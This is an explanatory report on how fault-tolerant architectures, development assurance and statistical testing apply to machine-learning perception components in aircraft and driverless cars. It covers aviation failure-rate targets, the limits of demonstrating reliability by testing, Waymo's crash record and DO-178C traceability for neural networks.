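# Fault-tolerant architectures, development assurance and hardware assurance for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

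## What gap are these measures meant to close?

A machine-learning (ML) component is a trained model, together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, that performs one function inside a larger system. It might find the runway in an aircraft's camera image, detect other aircraft, or detect pedestrians from a car. Engineers freeze the model before it enters service, so every copy computes the same function. They use ML components mostly for perception, where no one has written a conventional program that works as well. But trained models give wrong outputs far more often than aviation regulators allow for functions on which a flight depends.

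One response is to accept the imperfect component and build the rest of the system so that its mistakes do no harm. This approach uses practices much older than deep learning. A fault-tolerant architecture has spare channels, monitors that check outputs during operation, and a simpler fallback that takes over when a monitor rejects an output. Development assurance consists of planned reviews, tests and analyses that justify confidence that engineers have found and corrected their mistakes. Hardware assurance applies the same discipline to the electronics and adds an analysis of physical faults. How much these practices must achieve depends on how far the component falls short. Civil aviation is the best place to measure that shortfall because its regulators set numerical targets.

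### How aviation sets its targets

The safety record behind those targets is very good. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, cites the figure from the airlines' trade association.

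Regulators start from failure conditions rather than components. These are states of the aircraft caused by failures or errors, and regulators assess how bad each one would be. For large airplanes in the United States, the governing rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, revised the rule and brought it close to the European text. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five classes of severity and gives an acceptable probability for each.

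| Failure condition | Typical effect | Upper limit, average per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
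| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The letters in the last column come from ARP4754, an industry guideline that the FAA recognizes. A development assurance level (DAL) sets how much assurance work a function needs, from A, the strictest, down to E. Each software or hardware item also has its own level, the item development assurance level (IDAL), which a suitable architecture can sometimes lower.

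The catastrophic limit came from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was certifying Concorde, it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so it allowed one per ten million flight hours for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard on an airplane to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (10⁻⁷ divided by 100).

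The limit is an average over a whole fleet. If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours together, and a failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.09 times on average. This agrees with the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as an event not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. The agency treats the number as a guideline. It tolerates a factor of three, and it will not accept a favorable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

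No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and designers must assume that any one element will fail during any one flight. The exceptions are narrow, and applicants may not use probabilities to argue that a single failure is too implausible to count. A "single" failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so two channels count as one if the same cause can make both fail. For a design with several copies of a network, this definition may matter more than the 10⁻⁹ probability limit.

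The 2024 revision tightened the treatment of latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur, such as the failure of a monitor. Where a latent failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the FAA advises that the probability of the latent failure should not exceed one in a thousand. Once it is present, the remaining failures should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Together these limits allow a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is looser than the overall limit of 10⁻⁹, so the overall limit still applies.

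This arithmetic does not cover design mistakes. The FAA applies its probabilities only to causes that it calls "statistically controllable", such as a connector that breaks at a known rate, and a wrong requirement has no such rate. Engineers once dealt with design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. That still works for simple equipment, but a complex system has too many states to test. Development assurance replaces exhaustive testing for these systems, with more rigor where the consequences of failure are worse. Regulators therefore accept evidence of DAL A development as grounds for confidence in an airliner's flight-control software, without a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

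### The shortfall in numbers

George Pappas, the University of Pennsylvania engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent, whereas designers of safety-critical systems would like errors of 10⁻⁹. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports his remarks, which he made at a webinar on the study.

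Pappas did not tie his range to a particular task, but the National Academies committee's written version uses ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program must name the category of object in a photograph. An error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet counts as excellent. The committee compares that 95 percent accuracy with 99.99999999 percent (one nine more than 10⁻⁹ implies) and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

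ImageNet is a poor proxy for an aircraft function. A network that only has to find runways has a much narrower task, and its error rate could be far lower than 5 percent in good conditions and far higher in bad ones. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even an error rate a thousand times lower than 5 percent would mean one wrong output in every 20,000 inputs.

The committee traces the errors to the way models learn. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce the mistakes on a set of examples. It rarely removes all of them, and even a perfect score on the examples gives no guarantee about new images. Mathematical bounds on the error with new inputs rest on assumptions that do not hold in real use. The problem is worst for inputs unlike the training data, and with camera images it is hard even to define "unlike", because every image is far from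 every other when compared by raw pixels. An engineer also cannot find the gaps in what a model has learned by inspecting its internals, as a reviewer might find a missing branch in a program.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who also sat on the committee, told the webinar that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. A score of 97 percent on a test set does not show whether the errors are scattered at random or consist of every picture taken facing a low sun.

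### Why 95 percent and 10⁻⁹ do not compare directly

The accuracy figure is a rate per prediction, while the certification limit is a rate per flight hour. A camera system that works at 30 frames a second makes 108,000 predictions an hour. If every wrong frame caused a catastrophe, the permitted error rate would be 10⁻⁹ divided by 108,000, or about 10⁻¹⁴ per frame. An error rate of 5 percent is about five trillion times this limit, whereas comparing it directly with 10⁻⁹ gives a factor of only 50 million.

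That calculation is far too pessimistic, because most wrong frames do nothing. If a network misplaces the runway for a thirtieth of a second, the airplane has hardly moved before the next frame arrives. A missed aircraft ten miles away costs little if the network finds it a moment later. Write n for the number of predictions an hour, p for the probability that one is wrong, and h for the share of wrong predictions that lead to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophic predictions an hour is then

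n × p × h.

At 108,000 predictions an hour and an error rate of 5 percent, a network produces 5,400 wrong frames an hour. To stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than about two wrong frames in ten trillion may be catastrophic. The benchmark score gives the error rate, p, but doesn't measure h, the fraction of wrong frames that are catastrophic. That fraction depends on the aircraft, the phase of flight and everything downstream of the network. It also depends on what counts as an error. A benchmark marks a label right or wrong, but the danger from a landing system's position output depends on how far off it is and for how long.

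The other complication is that errors on successive frames are not independent. If they were, and each frame had a 0.05 probability of being wrong, the probability that eleven given frames were all wrong would be 0.05 to the eleventh power, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If harm required eleven wrong frames in a row, a little over a third of a second, the expected number of such runs in an hour would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is below the catastrophic limit, so a mediocre network and a short delay would be enough to close the gap.

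In practice, errors in consecutive frames are correlated, because the images show nearly the same scene and whatever confused the network in one, such as glare or an unusual surface, is still there in the next. If a wrong frame is followed by another wrong frame 99 times in 100, the probability of eleven wrong frames in a row rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 4.5 percent, even though the error rate per frame is the same. Correlation groups the errors into fewer episodes, but each one lasts long enough for the wrong outputs to steer an airplane.

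Standard engineering tools can hide the problem. A Kalman filter, the usual method for combining a stream of noisy measurements into an estimate of position, assumes that the measurement noise is "white", meaning that the error at one moment carries no information about the error at the next. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) mentions this as an assumption that a learned component has to fit when it joins a larger system. The filter smooths away isolated errors very well, but its estimate tends to follow a run of similar errors.

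The FAA also does not let applicants average the risk of a failure over the whole flight when the failure matters only in one phase. Applicants must meet the limit per flight, and the conversion to an hourly figure divides by one hour regardless of how long the flight lasts. A vision system that guides the last two minutes of an approach makes 3,600 predictions, so the allowed error probability would be about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per frame if every error were fatal.

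The treatment of weather is similar. If an airplane is designed to operate in a condition such as cloud, the applicant should usually assign a probability of one to encountering it. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some environmental factors, and an applicant can propose others with statistical evidence. But if an airplane is approved to land in fog, the manufacturer cannot justify a network that performs badly in fog just by saying that fog is rare.

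### Three ways for a component to go wrong

Whether redundancy, assurance or a monitor can help depends on the cause of a wrong output.

A *random fault* is physical. For example, a stray particle can flip a bit in the memory that holds one of the network's parameters and change the output. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen from test and service data, and a second computer with the same contents will almost certainly not have the same bit flip at the same moment.

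A *systematic fault* is a mistake in requirements, design or code. For example, a programmer might reverse the order of the color channels in the routine that prepares the camera image. Every copy of the software then contains the mistake, so a second computer running the same code repeats it. Reviews and tests can still find the mistake because there is a correct order to check against.

A *functional insufficiency* is a wrong output from a component that is working exactly as built. Dietterich's example is a self-driving car that meets an animal or a means of transport that its training data did not include. The hardware and code have no faults, but the function the network learned gives the wrong answer for this input. Running identical copies of the network does not help because they all learned the same function, and a code review would find no bug.

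Road-vehicle engineers have separate standards for these problems. ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers foreseeable misuse and systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. Problems of the second kind have no obvious place in American aviation guidance. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A gap in the training data could be classed as a requirements error, but that does not help engineers find the gap.

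A trained model thus does not fully fit either half of the aviation method. Engineers can estimate its error rate, as they can for hardware, and the rate is far from zero. But identical copies make the same errors when given the same inputs, as copies of software do. The numerical limits suit causes that are measurable and independent, and development assurance suits mistakes that people can find and correct. A functional insufficiency can be measurable but not independent, and it can remain even after everyone has done their work properly.

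### The proposal, and where its critics aim

Dietterich told the webinar that designers need redundancy and guardrails that detect a probable mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. Pappas likewise called for safety filters wherever machine learning enters a safety-critical setting. The idea is in keeping with aviation practice. The FAA lists eleven techniques of fail-safe design, among them redundancy, isolation and failure warnings, and remarks that one alone is seldom adequate. Set out as an argument, the proposal runs:

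1. The hardware fails rarely enough, and its failures stay contained.
2. The software does what its designers intended.
3. The architecture catches the errors that remain, including the model's own wrong outputs, often enough and in time.
4. Therefore the system meets its safety target.

The hardware premise covers random faults, and the software premise covers systematic faults. The architecture has to handle functional insufficiencies almost alone. If a component produced one hazardous output per thousand hours, the monitors and fallbacks could let through no more than one in a million of those outputs to keep the system's rate within one per billion hours.

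The hardware premise is the least criticized of the three. Some critics doubt it because neural networks need complex processors, and how well existing assurance methods apply to these is an open question. Others accept the premise but consider it irrelevant, because a mistake in the network will remain even if the chip runs it perfectly.

Goodloe, a NASA researcher, challenges the software premise more sharply in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. He says conventional assurance depends on an "actionable specification", a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough for engineers to check outputs against. Engineers refine it step by step into code and trace every test back to it. No such statement exists for perception. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, beyond many gigabytes of pictures. Without a specification, the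 claim that the software does what its designers intended means little for perception.

Goodloe applies the same objection to the architecture premise, because a monitor also needs a property it can check. It can verify that an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, because coordinates define the boundary, but it cannot verify that a classifier was right to report a bluebird. Goodloe acknowledges that the objection has limits. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write the specification and test a learned version against it.

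Other critics of the architecture premise doubt that redundant networks trained for the same task will fail on different inputs. If the networks fail together, the single-failure rule applies to the whole group. Statisticians object that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the premises need support from something other than testing. Some critics could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a common cause may make a component and its monitor fail at once.

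The most developed reply from the proposal's supporters revises the software premise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned avionics and so has a commercial interest in a route to certification. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the result, which they call learning assurance. It extends development assurance to data collection, training and the finished model's performance, and includes a check that the model keeps its performance when moved from the training computers to the aircraft. Their safety assessment combines the resulting performance guarantees with runtime monitoring and with filtering over time.

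On this account, the premises depend on one another. Cima and colleagues hold that a performance guarantee for unseen data assumes the data come from the distribution that engineers identified during development, and a monitor has to confirm this in flight. The National Academies committee says existing machine-learning methods have difficulty with that check, deciding whether the training data cover a new input well.

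## Can testing or operating experience show that a learned component is reliable enough?

Engineers test the reliability of connectors and valves by running them, counting the failures and comparing the rate with the limit. Nobody does this for the most critical functions in an aircraft, because the permitted failure rates are so low that no one could run the test long enough. This problem has little to do with neural networks.

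### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes would be unlikely if p were large, so such a run is evidence that p is small. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce the run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

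(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is approximately e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. By this rule of three, n trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of 3/n on the failure probability. The rule also applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

The table applies the rule to the aviation limits. The last column is again based on an assumed fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

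| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to log them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

If the fleet had no failures in its 90 million hours of service, the record would support an upper bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, still 33 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The airplanes would be retired long before they had flown enough hours to show that they met the limit.

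Two papers from 1993 made this argument standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear, on average, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

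Butler and Finelli also checked whether repairing bugs during testing reduces the testing time needed. They fitted a reliability growth model, which uses the record of failures and repairs to extrapolate the repaired program's reliability, to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

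Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. They took an observer with no prior information who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

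Without prior information, a system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only a one-half chance of running for another billion without failure. Prior information can raise that chance, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior information. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That assessor must already believe in the million hours before the test begins.

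### What a test set can support

Testing can show that a component meets a modest reliability target. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent cases without an error bound the error rate at 10⁻³. ML components have an advantage here because engineers can replay stored images through a frozen network much faster than a camera would deliver them.

But few networks handle thousands of hard cases without an error, and each error raises the bound. For n cases, the bound is about 4.7/n with one error, 7.8/n with three and 17/n with ten. A developer who finds ten errors therefore needs 17,000 cases to support the same claim of 10⁻³.

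Many proposals for certifying networks use a cruder bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. In its one-sided form, the probability that a test underestimates the true error rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test cases. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/(2ε²), or about 1.5/ε². To show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is less than 10⁻³ above the measured rate, a developer needs about 1.5 million cases, 500 times as many as the rule of three requires for 10⁻³. Unlike the rule of three, the inequality remains valid however many errors the test finds. Low error rates call for a small ε, and each tenfold reduction in ε requires 100 times as many cases.

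Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, nevertheless propose to certify networks at aviation levels by sampling. Their example is the camera system for a car's emergency braking, with a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹, and they use Hoeffding's inequality for the final bound. At the 99 percent confidence they suggest, estimating the failure rate to within 10⁻⁹ requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second.

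Part of their method avoids such deep sampling. For each image, they generate random variations and record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. They then fit a normal distribution to those values and use its tail to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. The estimate depends on the normal distribution still fitting far out in the tail, where there are no data. In one check on a language model, the method put the robustness at 94.44 percent, while exhaustive counting gave 94.61 percent. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. The procedure starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out the ordinary errors that a test set would reveal. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the values are not normally distributed, and that it covers only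 the disturbances the assessor chose to include.

Enough evidence is easier to collect for a runway detector with a less demanding reliability target. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes one from Xwing, a developer of autonomous cargo aircraft. The paper allows the detector to miss one runway per 10,000 approaches, since satellite and radio guidance can also lead the aircraft to the runway. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate requires 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. Xwing's cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on its aircraft could have recorded 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks.

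The certification set in the paper is much smaller, at 3,488 images from nine flights. If every image were an independent trial, a perfect score would bound the error rate at about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per image. But the images from one approach show the same runway in the same light. If each flight counts as a single trial, a perfect score only bounds the failure probability at 28 percent per flight. The number of images is almost no help in deciding which calculation is closer to the truth.

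Durand and colleagues use simulation to estimate the failure probability. Their algorithm searches for the boundary between success and failure, and weights each region by how often it should occur in service. An example run that they stopped early gave an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. Simulation needs far fewer samples, but the estimate depends on how realistic the rendered images are and on the assumed mix of approaches.

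### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures depend on four assumptions: the test cases are a random sample of actual use, they are independent, someone can tell a right output from a wrong one, and future conditions will resemble those of the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such assumptions hard to satisfy even for conventional software with a target of only 10⁻³. ML makes all four harder to satisfy, some more than others.

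Representative sampling is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) measure a classifier's reliability by the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from the "operational profile", the distribution of inputs in actual use. Their method combines an estimate of this profile with measurements of how often small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer. Engineers can list how often a landing system will encounter rain or a low sun, but that list doesn't specify a distribution over camera images, and the errors may depend on something nobody thought to list, such as fresh tar on a taxiway.

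Testing also requires a reliable way to decide whether each output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of judging each output. In perception, the oracle is often a person who marks objects in images. If that person is wrong once in 200 images, the test cannot confirm an error rate of one in 1,000 without some further check.

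Cases are not independent if they come from the same flight, camera or afternoon. Freezing the model helps with stability, because its parameters cannot drift and a network without memory cannot accumulate hidden state. But its inputs can still change, because airports repaint runways and a new lens coating may alter every image the camera produces.

### How conventional software gets past the limit

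For flight-control software, regulators accept development assurance in place of three billion hours of testing. This assurance gives some confidence that the software has no faults, in which case it would never fail through a design mistake, but it does not yield a failure rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to use conservative Bayesian inference to combine confidence that a system has no faults with a feasible amount of testing. In their example, assessors are 95 percent confident that the system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can conclude that it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing.

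The tenfold figure comes from a calculation that assumes a faulty version would fail at some constant but unknown rate. The method is "conservative" because it uses whichever rate makes the prediction worst. That rate lies between the extremes, since a high rate would probably have shown up during the test and a very low one would do little harm afterward. With 95 percent prior confidence, the probability of another 10n hours without a failure is at least 96 percent. For the observer with no prior information, the same test gives a probability of one in eleven.

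Nearly all of that 96 percent comes from the prior confidence. If there is a 95 percent chance that the software has no faults, then even without testing there is at least a 95 percent chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies. The catastrophic limit allows roughly a 9 percent chance of failure over the life of the 1,000-airplane fleet. Testing adds a little confidence and guards against the reviews having missed a fault that would cause frequent failures.

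Bootstrapping then allows the evidence to be gathered in stages. A successful airplane type may fly a billion hours, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so regulators may need confidence for only 100,000 hours at first. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing is enough for that, and ten copies can complete it in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support confidence in the next million. Three more tenfold steps bring the total to a billion.

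Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Without prior confidence, each failure-free period supports at most even odds of another of the same length, so the operator would be gambling with passengers' safety. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts the method when there is justified prior confidence. He also objects that early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but reply that the risk must already be tolerable on the first day, and that experience then lowers the estimate further. Their reply depends on the initial confidence being justified.

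Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures occur. If one does, the manufacturer investigates and repairs the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which such repairs, even imperfect ones, make a fleet markedly safer in the long run. A neural network is harder to repair, because retraining it to fix one error can cause errors on inputs it used to get right. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can do unlimited harm to a program's reliability, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix was good.

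### Can a trained model supply the prior confidence?

Perception networks are known to make errors, so the prior probability that one is perfect is close to zero. The calculation above therefore fails for them. If the confidence in perfection drops from 95 to 50 percent, the guaranteed chance of another 10n good hours drops to 60 percent. At zero there is no guarantee, because the method always allows for a failure rate high enough to invalidate the prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They hold that confidence in conventional software comes from a nearly complete understanding of how it works, and that such understanding is infeasible for a network developed by experiment.

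A supporter of learned components could answer that the argument does not require perfection, because strong prior confidence that the rate of *hazardous* outputs is below some tiny figure would do almost as well. Dong and colleagues present their method as a way to build such a prior from the operational profile and the robustness measurements. This is reasonable for a target such as 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁹ the prior would itself have to come from sampling, so the original problem would remain.

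Confidence in a component could also come from its makers having followed learning assurance to the letter, but that depends on how often the method has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has no prior view of a method and has seen it succeed in all n of n projects. They put the probability that it succeeds in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Learning assurance is too new to have a long record of successes, and confirming each one would take a fleet's lifetime.

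The same formula is awkward for conventional software, whose development process also lacks a numerical proof but does have a track record. Levy and Perl repeat the claim that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard. But Bloomfield and Rushby count the crashes caused by MCAS, an automatic control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, among failures in which the components may meet their requirements and the requirements may be faulty. The record therefore concerns whether software meets its specification. A network that misreads an unfamiliar scene has a problem closer to that of the 737 MAX, and the record is no evidence that such problems are rare.

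### What driverless cars have shown

If developers cannot establish confidence in a learned component before it enters service, operating experience might provide it. The best operating evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars combine learned perception with several kinds of sensor. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with its estimate for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, it reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

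These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives a difference of 55 for serious crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Even with so few events, the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's expected number is 7.8, which is 87 percent below the human figure, provided that Waymo has estimated the human figure correctly.

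Deaths are too rare to support any such conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so average drivers would have had about three over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 11 per billion miles, which is roughly the human rate. Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to the newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit him. The Waymo was probably not to blame, but Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one fatal crash, the bound rises to about 17 per billion miles, and crashes outside those twelve months could raise it further.

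At an average of 30 miles an hour, that bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 500 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Showing a fatal-crash rate of one per billion miles, a tenth of the human rate, would take three billion miles without a death. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 and would need 15 years at that pace. Even a tenfold improvement may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers cause ten times as many. They think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take Waymo 150 years at the same pace.

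The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently studied ordinary crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers reviewed 736 reports on several companies' vehicles and judged that a human driver would probably have told the police about only 22 percent of them. Carrier Management (2026) gives the resulting count as 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The difference of 68 percent is far too large to be chance, but it varies by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) lists reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate in Austin, from a small sample, was slightly higher than the human one.

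Most of the dispute is about the figures for human drivers. People often do not report minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report every contact. To compensate, Waymo raises the human injury count, by 32 percent according to Clubic. Even without this correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Other differences are harder to remove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the comparison excludes motorways, covers places with almost no snow and does not adjust for the time of day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure regardless of how well it drives.

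Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suspect that the comparison with human drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, since the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. A comparison with human drivers in new cars with the same braking technology would test the driving software more fairly. Koopman adds that aggregate safety figures can obscure unusual cases. Average crash rates could fall even if driverless cars had a new kind of failure that human drivers almost never have, and if that failure were rare, it would hardly affect the totals.

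None of these objections makes it likely that Waymo's cars have more injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. But the crash record covers the whole vehicle, so it does not give an error rate for any network inside. The camera network might miss a pedestrian every day without affecting the crash count if the other sensors detected the pedestrian. The record also would not apply to an airplane, which cannot pull over when its software's confidence in its output is low.

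## What does software development assurance prove about a trained model?

Regulators rely on development assurance for flight software, under the standard DO-178C. DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, with more at the stricter levels. The central objectives form a chain from what the aircraft needs down to the instructions in the computer, and each link should rule out a particular kind of mistake.

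### The chain for conventional software

Suppose the system requirement is for a program to warn the crew when the aircraft drifts from its selected altitude. Engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, for example to sound a tone when the aircraft has been more than 200 feet off that altitude for one second. Reviewers compare the two requirements to rule out a program that solves the wrong problem, such as one that warns only of a descent.

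Low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from. In this example, they might require the software to compare the measured and selected altitudes every 50 milliseconds, add one to a counter if they differ by more than 200 feet, reset the counter otherwise, and sound the tone when the counter reaches 20. A second review checks that the design hasn't lost or distorted any part of the high-level requirement, and a third checks the code for mistakes. Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and back, to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

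Engineers then derive tests from the requirements and run them on the compiled program, with normal inputs and with abnormal ones such as the output of a failed altitude sensor. The tests should catch errors that the reviews missed and errors that the compiler or the computer introduced.

The last link is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests executed. Suppose the programmer had added a branch that silences the tone below 1,000 feet. No requirement calls for testing that branch, so the tests would probably not execute it, and the coverage analysis would reveal this. The branch should then be removed, unless a requirement or a test is missing. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at Level A engineers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome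 by itself.

AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by a research consortium of aircraft makers, avionics companies, NASA and the FAA, attributes confidence in flight software to requirements-based checks combined with a structure that engineers can inspect. Together they support the claim that the program does what its requirements call for and nothing else. Safety engineers rely on that claim because they enter no failure rate for software in their calculations.

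### A network in the same chain

Like the altitude program, a network that reads runway signs can have high-level requirements written in ordinary text, such as recognizing a given kind of sign in rain from 10 to 16 meters away. The network's architecture and weights (the parameters set in training) specify every multiplication and addition, so a programmer can write code directly from them. The trained model can therefore serve as the low-level requirements, and reviewers can check the code against it as they would for any other program.

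The chain of traceability breaks one link higher, between the text and the model. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes mapping the weights to particular functions as practically impossible, because a training algorithm set them automatically. An engineer cannot identify the weights that handle rain, or any weights that serve no requirement. The kind of trace that would have exposed the extra branch in the altitude program therefore cannot be made for the weights.

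Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to achieve. The code for a typical network layer multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. The same few lines run for every neuron and every image. Even the code's one decision, whether a sum is negative, usually has both outcomes many times within a single image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input executed 100 percent of a network's code. In the altitude program, full coverage means the tests have exercised every written rule. A network's behavior depends on its weights, and running the lines that multiply them reveals little about that behavior.

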